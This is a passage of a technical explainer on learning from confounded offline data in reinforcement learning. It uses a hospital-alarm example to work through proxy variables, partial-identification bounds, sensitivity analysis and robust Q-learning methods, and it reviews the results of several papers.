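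| Sounding | Severe | 0.784 | 0.027 |

The two rows for a silent alarm give two equations, whose solution is h = 4/3 when W = 0 and h = −1/3 when W = 1. In the first row, for example, 0.784 × 4/3 − 0.216 × 1/3 = 0.973. The rows for a sounding alarm have the same solution. Half of all patients have W = 1, so the recovery rate under either intervention is

0.5 × 4/3 − 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.5

and the effect of the alarm is 0.

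The values 4/3 and −1/3 can't be recovery rates. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) explains that the bridge gives the causal response only after averaging over W. The method works because the nurse's rating sorts patients into groups with different mixtures of mild and severe cases. A function of the blood test that matches recovery in all of these mixtures also matches it in the ward's overall mixture.

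### What the proxies have to satisfy

An analyst can use the log to check the invertibility condition. For binary proxies, it means that the rating and the blood test are correlated among patients with the same alarm reading. In the table, among patients with a silent alarm, the share with W = 1 rises from 0.216 at one rating to 0.385 at the other. If the shares were equal, the two equations would have the same left-hand side and no unique solution. Small errors in the data would cause large errors in h if the shares were nearly equal.

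The proxies must also be detailed enough. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) explains that, for categorical variables, the proxy Z must have at least as many categories as the hidden variable. Miao and colleagues require this of both proxies. If severity had three levels, two yes-or-no proxies would generally not be enough. For continuous variables, a condition called completeness replaces invertibility.

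The two independence conditions are harder to defend because they involve severity itself. Suppose the noise of a sounding alarm disturbs patients and raises the chance that W = 1 by 0.1, whatever their severity. The alarm still has no effect on recovery, but the bridge method now gives recovery rates of 0.58 when every alarm sounds and 0.42 when every alarm is silent. This small violation creates a false benefit of 0.17. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) also warns that invalid proxies on the treatment side will generally bias the result.

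*Semiparametric proximal causal inference* gives a medical example of plausible proxies, with earlier immunisation visits as Z and diagnoses such as injuries and eye or ear disorders as W. According to *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026), the restrictions are most credible when the order of events, the study design or scientific knowledge supports them.

Earlier readings of the alarm are a risky choice for Z. If today's alarm might affect recovery, yesterday's might too, which would break the second condition. A nurse's rating that nobody sees during treatment would be safer.

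One proxy is enough in special cases. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) reviews earlier results for a categorical proxy whose error rates are known. If a laboratory had established that the blood test is right 80% of the time, an analyst could recover the distribution of severity from the recorded test results without the nurse's rating.

Testing whether a feature has any effect can also require less than measuring the effect. If the alarm does not affect recovery at any level of severity, one bridge function should fit every alarm reading. The same two values of h fit all four rows of the table. Miao and colleagues turn this into a statistical test that can work even when Z has fewer categories than the hidden variable.

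*Discovering Causal Relationships using Proxy Variables under Unmeasured Confounding* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) develops a test that uses only W and also covers continuous variables. The test checks whether a function of W can reproduce the distribution of the outcome at every value of the feature. It can't help when the alarm and the blood test each have two values, because two equations with two unknowns have a solution whether or not the alarm affects recovery. The test is more informative for a feature with many values, such as heart rate. Wu and colleagues show that it can still miss an effect when W and the outcome are strongly related, and they add a negative control exposure for such cases.

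### Proxies in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have mostly used proxies instead to estimate the value of a policy when the logging policy used information that the learner lacks. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) had already extended Robins's g-formula in this direction, using bridge functions for treatments given at several times.

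In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) use the previous and current observations as the two proxies for a hidden context, such as a patient's frailty, that affects the logged action, the reward and the next state. For each step, the method estimates the matrix of probabilities of the current observation given the previous one and the action, and inverts it. Multiplying these inverses by other observable probabilities gives the distribution of rewards under a new policy. They note that this fails if the context takes a fresh value at every step, because the previous observation carries no information about the current context.

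One test of the correction used a simulated intensive-care task with four observed health states, three levels of treatment and a hidden risk that was either low or high. Across 1,000 simulated episodes, the policy learned with the correction earned about 1.4% more reward than one learned without it. Predictions of patients' future health were also more accurate with the correction from the second step onwards.

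This is weak support for the theory, because the simulation does not meet the theory's assumptions. One of the matrices that must be invertible links the previous observation to the full state, but the observation has four values and the state has eight, and an eight-by-four matrix has no inverse. The same mismatch arises whenever the full state consists of the observation plus a hidden context that can vary independently of it. Longer stretches of history could supply proxies with more values. The method also corrects only the reward, while its model of the next state still averages over the hidden contexts in which the logged actions occurred.

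Even a valid correction identifies only the expected reward of a policy. It doesn't separate an observed feature's effect on the reward from the hidden context's effect. To learn whether the alarm affects recovery, an analyst would have to repeat the analysis with the alarm as the treatment and find other proxies for severity.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues make a simpler use of proxies in experiments that accompany their survey. They simulated three one-step tasks, in which an agent sets a drug dose, a price or a bid for an advertisement. The best action depends on a hidden variable U. The log contains an unbiased but noisy proxy for U, while the logging policy acted on a biased estimate of it. Their method, PACE, learns a policy and a reward model that take the proxy as an ordinary input, without a bridge function.

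| | With proxy | Without proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the policy | 0.712 | 0.432 |
| Average error in estimating a policy's value | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Correlation of estimated and true value | 0.17 | about 0 |

Reward rose mainly because one policy could see the proxy, which was a good signal of the best action. The proxy is a confounded feature in these tasks, and hiding it from the policy reduced reward by about 40%. The results therefore agree with the ward where treatment must match severity. They don't show that conditioning on a noisy proxy removes confounding, and the correlation of 0.17 suggests that value estimates remained poor.

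### Recording the hidden variable in the log

A hospital that can measure severity, even for a limited period, can test whether the alarm affects recovery by comparing patients of the same severity. All mild patients recover and no severe patients do, whether or not the alarm sounds, so the alarm has no effect. A review of 1,000 patients' charts should find about 50 mild cases with a sounding alarm and 50 severe cases with a silent one. The test depends on these mismatches, because if the alarm were perfectly accurate, patients of the same severity would all have the same alarm state.

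The comparison assumes that severity is the only hidden cause the alarm shares with recovery. The hospital also has to measure severity before the alarm can influence it, because a rating made at discharge might already reflect the effects of a noisy alarm.

A variable available for research may be missing when a policy is in use. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study the case where logs contain every variable that influenced the logged decisions, including some that will not be available to the deployed policy. The law might bar a clinical tool from using a patient's socioeconomic status, or a laboratory result might arrive too late.

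Deleting such variables before training can bias the estimated value of a policy, even if the policy can't use them. Suppose doctors in the ward gave an ineffective drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and the deployed policy will see only the alarm. If the analyst deletes severity and reweights the log using the alarm alone, the estimated recovery rate is 0.36 for treating everyone and 0.64 for treating nobody. The true rate is 0.5 for both policies.

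Kim and colleagues keep the full log for estimation and restrict only the policy. Their weight for a logged action is

λ_t = π(A_t | history without the hidden variables) / π_b(A_t | full history)

where π is the new policy and π_b is the logging policy. To evaluate treating everyone, a treated mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and a treated severe patient gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. Treated mild patients make up 10% of the log and all of them recover, so the estimate is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is correct.

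Their full estimator adds a model of future rewards. With ρ_{1:t} for the product of the weights up to step t, γ for the discount on later rewards and H_t for the full history, it averages the following quantity over all logged patients:

V̂_1(H_1) + Σ_t γ^{t−1} ρ_{1:t} [ R_t + γ V̂_{t+1}(H_{t+1}) − Q̂_t(H_t, A_t) ]

The first term is the model's prediction of the policy's value, and the sum corrects it using the rewards in the log. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the weights and the errors in the reward model, so it is small if both are reasonably accurate. The method requires the same conditions as the g-formula.

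Kim and colleagues varied how strongly 3 withheld variables confounded the log in synthetic data with 20 available variables and 8,000 sequences of five decisions. Without this confounding, deleting the withheld variables did little harm. As it grew stronger, the policies learned after deletion got worse and their 95% confidence intervals missed the true value far too often. The new method performed close to a learner that could also use the withheld variables at deployment.

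With the full log, an analyst can also estimate how much a missing variable would add to the policy's value. Kim and colleagues used half of the data to learn one policy with the variable and one without it, then compared the two policies' estimated values on the other half. They applied this to a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with eight possible treatments. The withheld variables were a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers.

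| Variable made available | Average gain in the policy's value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disease subtype | 6.05 | 5.58 to 6.53 |
| Cognitive test score | −0.10 | −0.20 to 0.00 |
| The four biomarkers | −0.14 to 0.04 | All include 0 |

In this simulator, policies trained with and without correction for the withheld variables performed about equally well. Performance improved only when the subtype was available at deployment. Even so, under a rule that required clear evidence of a benefit, the procedure selected the subtype for collection in only 58.7% of repetitions when collecting it was free.

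These gains measure decision relevance, so they do not show whether the subtype or any of the other variables affects the course of the disease.

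## What can be concluded when the hidden influence cannot be removed?

If a hospital cannot randomise the alarm, measure severity or find suitable proxies, it can still work out a range for the alarm's effect on recovery. It can also look for a policy that does acceptably well in the worst case that fits the log.

### The range of effects that fit the log

To find the recovery rate with every alarm silent, we need to know how each patient would do with a silent alarm. The ward's log answers this for the half of patients whose alarms were silent anyway. For the other half, the log has no answer. With silent alarms, all of them might have recovered, or none. For a binary reward, this gives

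P(R = 1, X = x) ≤ P(R = 1 | do(X = x)) ≤ P(R = 1, X = x) + P(X ≠ x)

| Intervention | Lowest recovery rate | Highest recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Silence every alarm | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 |
| Sound every alarm | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 |

The effect of silencing the alarms therefore lies between 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. This range includes the true effect in the original ward (0) and in the rival ward where the alarm determines recovery (0.8).

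More patients would not narrow the range. For any binary feature and reward, its ends are

lowest effect = −P(R = 0, X = 0) − P(R = 1, X = 1)

highest effect = P(R = 1, X = 0) + P(R = 0, X = 1)

The lowest possible effect is never above 0 and the highest is never below 0, so we can't tell from the log alone whether silencing helps or harms. The range between them is always 1 wide, half the width of the −1 to 1 range possible without data.

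Further assumptions narrow the range of possible effects. If the noise of an alarm never helps anyone recover, the effect of silencing is at least 0. If patients with sounding alarms would do no better than the other patients under either intervention, the effect is at most 0.8, the raw difference in the log. Both assumptions are plausible in a hospital, but together they still allow any effect from 0 to 0.8.

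The economist Charles Manski used this kind of reasoning in 1989. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, apply it to actions and combine several logs by taking the tightest limit from any of them. The same method works for the alarm if patients in different hospitals would respond to it in the same way. In hospital B, the alarm sounds for every severe patient and 60% of mild ones. If it sounded for every patient there, the recovery rate would have to be between 0.3 and 0.5. Combining this range with hospital A's limits for silent alarms gives an effect between −0.05 and 0.65, which rules out the rival model's 0.8 but not an effect of 0.

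### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Instead of allowing every possible hidden cause, an analyst can ask how strong one would have to be to explain the association. Suppose R = βX + γU + noise, where the noise is unrelated to X and U. A regression that omits U gives X the coefficient

β + γδ

where δ is the slope of U on X. The second term is the omitted-variable bias. If the regression includes other recorded features, δ is the slope with those features held constant. The alarm's coefficient of −0.8, worked out earlier, is all bias (β = 0, γ = −1 and δ = 0.8).

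A sensitivity analysis finds which values of γ and δ would make β zero. Here their product must be −0.8. If U has two values, it can't change the chance of recovery by more than 100 percentage points, so one of its values must be at least 80 percentage points more common among patients whose alarms are sounding than among other patients. A weak hidden cause therefore can't be the full explanation.

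For a hidden variable with unknown units, γ and δ are hard to interpret. We can replace them with two shares of variance. Let s_X be the share of the feature's variance that U explains, and s_R the share of the reward's remaining variance that U explains once X is known. Then

bias² = [ s_R · s_X / (1 − s_X) ] × (variance of R remaining after X) / (variance of X)

Severity explains 64% of the alarm's variance and all of the remaining variance in recovery. The formula gives a squared bias of (0.64 / 0.36) × (0.09 / 0.25) = 0.64, so the bias is 0.8 in size, as expected.

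A convenient summary is the value s at which a hidden cause with s_X = s_R = s would account for the entire association. This value solves s² / (1 − s) = r² / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between feature and reward. The next table gives s for three alarms, none of which affects recovery.

| Alarm matches severity | Apparent effect | Share s needed to explain it away |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.2 | 18% |
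| 75% of the time | 0.5 | 43% |
| 90% of the time | 0.8 | 71% |

A more accurate alarm has a false effect that is harder to explain away, so a high value of s is evidence of a real effect only if a hidden cause that strong is implausible.

### Choosing a benchmark

Analysts usually judge whether an assumed limit on the hidden cause's influence is plausible by comparing it with the influence of recorded variables. Bruns-Smith and Zhou, in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, give a hypothetical example in which smoking status is the strongest recorded influence on a treatment decision. An analyst who doubts that any unrecorded variable matters more can use the strength of smoking's influence as the limit, and can measure that strength by leaving smoking out of the model and seeing how much the predictions change.

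This benchmark could mislead in the ward. Suppose the log contains the blood test that matches severity 80% of the time. The test explains 23% of the alarm's variance and 17% of the remaining variance in recovery, both far below the 71% needed. Leaving the test out of the regression raises the alarm's apparent effect only from 0.67 to 0.80. An analyst who assumed no hidden variable was much stronger than the blood test would conclude that the alarm affects recovery.

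The benchmark fails because the blood test is a noisy measurement of severity, the hidden variable, so severity has a much stronger influence than the test. A better benchmark starts from a list of specific hidden causes that clinicians consider plausible. If another hospital has measured severity, its records can supply both shares directly.

### When the doctors knew more than the log records

If the logging policy also used severity, the estimated effect of the action is biased too, and the g-formula no longer gives a policy's true value. Keeping the alarm in the state can reduce or create this bias, depending on what the doctors knew.

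In an earlier version of the ward, doctors gave an ineffective drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Adjusting for the alarm alone made the drug appear to lower the recovery rate by 28 percentage points. Without that adjustment, the apparent drop grows to 60 points, because 20% of treated patients recover, compared with 80% of untreated ones.

Now suppose the doctors don't judge severity. They give the drug to 80% of patients in one wing, which has all the faulty sensors, and to 20% of patients elsewhere. The log records neither the wing nor the faults. Since the wing has no effect on recovery, ignoring the alarm gives the correct answer, but adjusting for it introduces bias because the alarm is a collider, affected by both sensor faults and severity.

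| Doctors acted on | Drug's apparent effect without the alarm | With a silent alarm | With a sounding alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | −0.60 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| The wing | 0 | −0.28 | +0.28 |

In the second case, a learner whose input includes the alarm would treat only patients whose alarm sounds. It would predict that 64% of patients recover, but only 50% would.

An analyst also has to weigh bias against the information a feature gives the policy. In the simulated bandits of da Costa Cunha and colleagues, the policy that received the noisy proxy had a larger advantage when the logging policy was more biased.

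### Limiting the hidden influence on actions

Bruns-Smith and Zhou limit how much the hidden variable can change the odds of a logged action. For a recorded state s, hidden variable u and action a, they assume

1/Λ ≤ (odds of a given s and u) / (odds of a given s) ≤ Λ

When Λ = 1, the hidden variable has no influence on the action. In the ward where doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, half of all patients receive the drug, so the overall odds of treatment are 1. The odds are 4 for severe patients and 1/4 for mild ones, so the smallest valid Λ is 4 if the analyst ignores the alarm.

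The limit on the odds restricts how far the logged outcomes can differ from those under an intervention. Let π_b(a | s) be the probability of the action given only the recorded state, and let

α = π_b(a | s) + (1 − π_b(a | s)) / Λ

If Y is the reward plus the value of the next state, the lowest expected value consistent with the assumption is

α × (average of Y) + (1 − α) × (average of the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) of Y)

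For the policy of treating everyone, with Λ = 4, α is 0.625. The recovery rate of treated patients is 0.2, and the lowest fifth of their outcomes are all failures, so the worst-case recovery rate is 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125. A similar calculation gives the best case.

| Λ | Recovery if everyone is treated | Recovery if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.70 to 0.85 |
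| 4 | 0.125 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.875 |
| No limit | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.90 |

The true rate is 0.5 in both columns. With Λ below 4, we would wrongly conclude that the drug is harmful. With Λ at 4 or above, the ranges allow for the drug having no effect. With no limit on Λ, the ranges are the same as those from Manski's reasoning.

The right value of Λ also depends on which other features are in the state. If the analyst keeps the alarm in the state, the smallest valid Λ rises from 4 to 11.4, although the doctors behave as before. It rises because treatment is uncommon among patients with a silent alarm, so a severe patient in that group has much higher odds of treatment than the group's average.

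For longer decisions, the algorithm works backwards from the last step:

1. Estimate the logging policy from the recorded states.
2. For each logged step, add the reward to the estimated value of the next state.
3. Estimate the cut-off for the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) of these totals in each state and action.
4. Use a regression to estimate the worst-case value, then choose the action where it is highest.

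A correction in step 4 reduces the effect of errors in the cut-off. In simulations with 25 features and 5,000 records, it lowered the mean squared error of the estimated value from 0.69 to 0.41 when Λ was 2, and from 433 to 2.7 when Λ was 15.

### When the hidden cause persists

The method requires the hidden variable to be memoryless, meaning that past data provide no further information about it once the current recorded state is known. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under faithfulness and some technical conditions, this holds if and only if the recorded states have the Markov property. An analyst can therefore check the requirement by testing whether earlier states improve predictions of the next state, given the current one.

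The ward would fail this test if severity lasted throughout a stay. Adding a few past readings helps when the hidden variable's past values affect its later values only briefly. For lasting influences such as socioeconomic status, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise collecting better measurements or using a POMDP instead.

They also simulated a health problem in which the hidden variable kept its value from one step to the next 85% of the time. An aggressive treatment helped in one hidden condition and harmed in the other. The logging policy used this treatment more often when it would help, so the treatment looked better than it was. The scores below are average total rewards over five steps.

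| Learning method | Current state only | With one earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −2.34 | −2.19 |
| Robust, Λ = 2 | −2.01 | −1.82 |
| Robust, Λ = 4 | −1.82 | −1.57 |

The robust policies did better than the standard one but recovered less than a third of its loss relative to always choosing the moderate treatment, which would have earned 0. The smallest valid Λ was about 2, but larger values helped, perhaps because the simulation violated the memoryless assumption.

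Bounds also widen as the number of steps grows. In a simple linear model with normally distributed noise, Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that the worst-case loss grows only logarithmically with Λ. With the number of steps, it grows linearly if the system is stable and can grow exponentially if it isn't. The bounds for a long treatment plan may therefore be uninformative even when the hidden influence on each decision is modest.

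They applied the method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, with a reward of 1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. Their test supported adding two earlier time steps to the state. Leaving out recorded variables one at a time suggested a Λ of 1.42 at the 90th percentile and 2.48 at the 99th. As Λ increased, the learned policies relied less on fluids alone and more on vasopressors.

Some clinical studies also favour limiting fluids, but the records aren't enough to confirm that the robust policies would save more patients. The benchmark is hard to interpret here as well, because the state variables are outputs of a preprocessing step, not individual clinical measurements. A doctor can judge whether a hidden factor is likely to matter more than smoking, but can't make that comparison with an unnamed coordinate.

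### Assuming only a range for the reward

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do without a limit on the hidden influence. They assume a memoryless hidden variable and a known lowest reward, r_min. Their worst-case version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursive equation for values, is

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × { E[R | s, a] + γ E[max_a′ Q(S′, a′) | s, a] } + (1 − P(a | s)) × { r_min + γ min_s′ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) }

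where γ is now the discount on later rewards. The first part uses the outcomes of cases where the logging policy took action a. The second covers the cases where it did something else. For these, the equation assigns the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. With a single decision, this gives 0.10 for treating everyone in the ward and 0.40 for treating nobody, as in the last row of the earlier table.

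The resulting bound can be extremely low. Suppose that every action in a state earns 1 and leads back to the same state, and that the discount is 0.99. The true value is 100. If the logging policy chose each of two actions half of the time, and the environment also contains a dead end worth 0, the equation becomes

Q = 0.5 × (1 + 0.99 Q) + 0.5 × 0

and Q is 0.99, about 1% of the true value.

A loose bound can still help in choosing actions, but it favours those the logging policy took often. In a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, an action that always earns 1 but appears in 10% of the log has a lower bound of 0.1. An action that earns 0.5 on average and appears in the other 90% has a lower bound of 0.45, so the worst-case policy would choose it.

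Li and colleagues used the equation to build Causal-DQN, a version of the Deep Q-Network (DQN). It looks for the worst next state among a random sample, so its estimates only approximate the bound. They tested it on 12 Atari games in which a skilled program saw the whole screen while the learner saw only part. In Pong, for example, they hid the opponent from the learner. The skilled program shot towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked more effective to the learner than they were.

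| Learner | Source of experience | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-DQN | Skilled program | 1.04 |
| DQN | Its own play | 0.13 |
| DQN | Skilled program | 0.10 |
| DQN with memory | Skilled program | 0.09 |

A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches the skilled program. Causal-DQN outscored the skilled program in seven games, even though it received less of the screen as input.

This is a large improvement, but the comparison does not show how much of it comes from handling confounding. None of the three baselines imitates the skilled program or avoids actions that it rarely took. Causal-DQN's penalty has nearly the same effect as doing both, which would help when learning from an expert even without confounding. Training also stopped after one million steps, but Li and colleagues report that the DQN learning from its own play usually began to improve after about three million.

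The researchers chose which parts of the screen to hide, using maps of what influenced the skilled program's decisions. For example, they judged that Pong's scoreboard wasn't needed to win, so Causal-DQN received a screen without it and did not have to discover this itself.

### Learning from images that omit what the expert knew

Similar confounding can arise when robots learn from video. An expert program with access to the exact position of every object may produce the actions, while the learner gets only blurry images in which some objects are hidden. *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the worst-case equation to this setting.

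A robot arm's movements are continuous, so the probability of any exact movement is zero and P(a | s) is no longer usable. Their algorithm instead trains a classifier D to distinguish movements typical of the log from those of the new policy. It also trains several value networks and scores each movement by

D × (average of the networks) + (1 − D) × (lowest of the networks)

Taking the lowest of the networks' estimates follows the logic of the bound but doesn't guarantee a lower limit, because the estimates of networks trained on the same confounded log can all be too high.

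The researchers tested the algorithm on 25 simulated tasks, such as moving cubes and solving puzzles. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. FQL is the method they built on, and ReBRAC was the best of the other baselines overall.

| Task group | ReBRAC | FQL | Causal version of FQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 82 | 65 | 81 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Scene | 28 | 41 | 43 |
| Small puzzle | 20 | 20 | 26 |
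| Large puzzle | 5 | 11 | 13 |

On average, the causal version succeeded about 1.2 times as often as FQL. Much of the gain came from the single-cube tasks, where ReBRAC, which does not correct for confounding, did equally well. Results generally got worse with more value networks, which Li and colleagues attribute to excessive pessimism.

Performance drops when learners get images instead of exact positions, by nearly 80% in some cases, and this drop has been attributed to confounding. But learning from images is harder for other reasons too. A comparison in which the expert also chose its actions from the images would separate these causes.

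### Using bounds to speed up later learning

An agent that can eventually practise in the real environment needs less from a confounded log. The log only has to suggest where to explore, because the agent can correct its mistakes. One way to provide such suggestions is potential-based reward shaping, which adds a bonus for moving to more promising states:

new reward = r + φ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ is an estimate of how promising a state is. With discounting, φ(s′) is multiplied by the discount factor. The bonuses cancel along a path, so a poor choice of φ can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

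For reward shaping, Li and colleagues use an upper bound on each state's value as φ. Their equation mirrors the one in Causal-DQN but uses the highest possible reward and the best next state instead of the lowest and worst. They illustrate the method with a walking robot that receives more reward when it is stable. To regain its balance, the robot must match a step size that the log does not record. When the robot is unstable, a competent demonstrator always matches this step size and an incompetent one never does.

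| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable | Bonus for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Competent demonstrator's log | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Incompetent demonstrator's log | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Upper bounds from both logs | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The upper bounds are far above the true values, but the difference between the bounds equals the difference between the true values. This isn't guaranteed, because two valid upper bounds can rank a pair of states in the wrong order if one is looser than the other.

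In simulated grid worlds, the demonstrators could sense the wind but the learner could not. One demonstrator crossed near lava only when the air was still. Shaping with ordinary value estimates drew the learner towards this route, where the wind pushed it into the lava. The learner found the safe route sooner when the shaping used the upper bounds instead. In an empty grid, the bounds had no advantage over the other shaping methods.

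Bruns-Smith and Zhou also used upper bounds from a confounded log to limit how optimistic an online learner could be. In their simulation, this cut the total reward lost over 250 practice runs by more than half. Treating the log as unconfounded made the loss over ten times larger than the loss from learning without the log.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) adapts the shaping method to robots with continuous movements. It approximates several parts of the equation, for example by searching for the best next state among nearby predicted ones, so φ may no longer be a true upper bound. The method was tested on 18 versions of simulated robot tasks, each with some sensor readings hidden from the learner. Scores are relative to those of SAC, a standard algorithm, learning without shaping.

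| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with causal shaping | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| SAC with memory | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| SAC with shaping by T-REX | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SAC with shaping by CQL | 0.85 | 0.85 |

T-REX and CQL are shaping methods that ignore confounding. Causal shaping gave a modest improvement in the typical task, though in many tasks the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. It made no difference when the researchers hid all of a hopping robot's joint and torso angles.

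Memory failed in several complex tasks but helped a lot in others. With four velocity readings hidden from the hopping robot, SAC with memory scored 3,468, compared with 1,442 for causal shaping and 372 for plain SAC. Velocity can be worked out from successive positions, so here the missing information could be recovered from the history, and no worst-case bound was needed.

### A worst-case policy can still silence the alarm

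The policy methods limit the damage from hidden influences on the action. They do not classify the recorded state's features as causes or non-causes of reward, so they may still treat a confounded feature as a cause.

Return to the ward where the agent can silence a sounding alarm at a cost of 0.1 and nothing it does affects recovery. Suppose nurses silenced half of the sounding alarms at random, so there is no action confounding. If the state contains only the current reading, patients with a silent final reading recover at a rate of 0.633, and those with a sounding one at a rate of 0.1. With a lowest immediate reward of −0.1, the worst-case equation gives

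Q(sounding, silence) = 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0.633) + 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0.1) = 0.267

Q(sounding, leave) = 0.5 × (0 + 0.1) + 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0.1) = 0.05

The policy silences every alarm, although the true value is 0 for silencing and 0.1 for leaving the alarm on. The supposed lower bound for silencing is above its true value. The equation assumes that hidden variables are memoryless, but severity persists after the nurse silences the alarm.

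If the nurses had silenced only 5% of the alarms, the equation would have scored leaving them on higher than silencing them, at 0.095 to 0.038. Leaving them on is the right decision, but it would have scored higher only because silencing was rare. Once nurses silence more than about one alarm in eight, silencing scores higher.

Robust fitted Q-iteration does no better with this state, because the nurses chose at random. The correct Λ is therefore 1, which reduces the method to ordinary Q-iteration. The method's test of the Markov property could reveal the problem, because the first alarm reading still predicts recovery when the final reading is known. Adding the first reading to the state corrects the worst-case equation as well, which then gives 0 for silencing the alarm and 0.05 for leaving it on.
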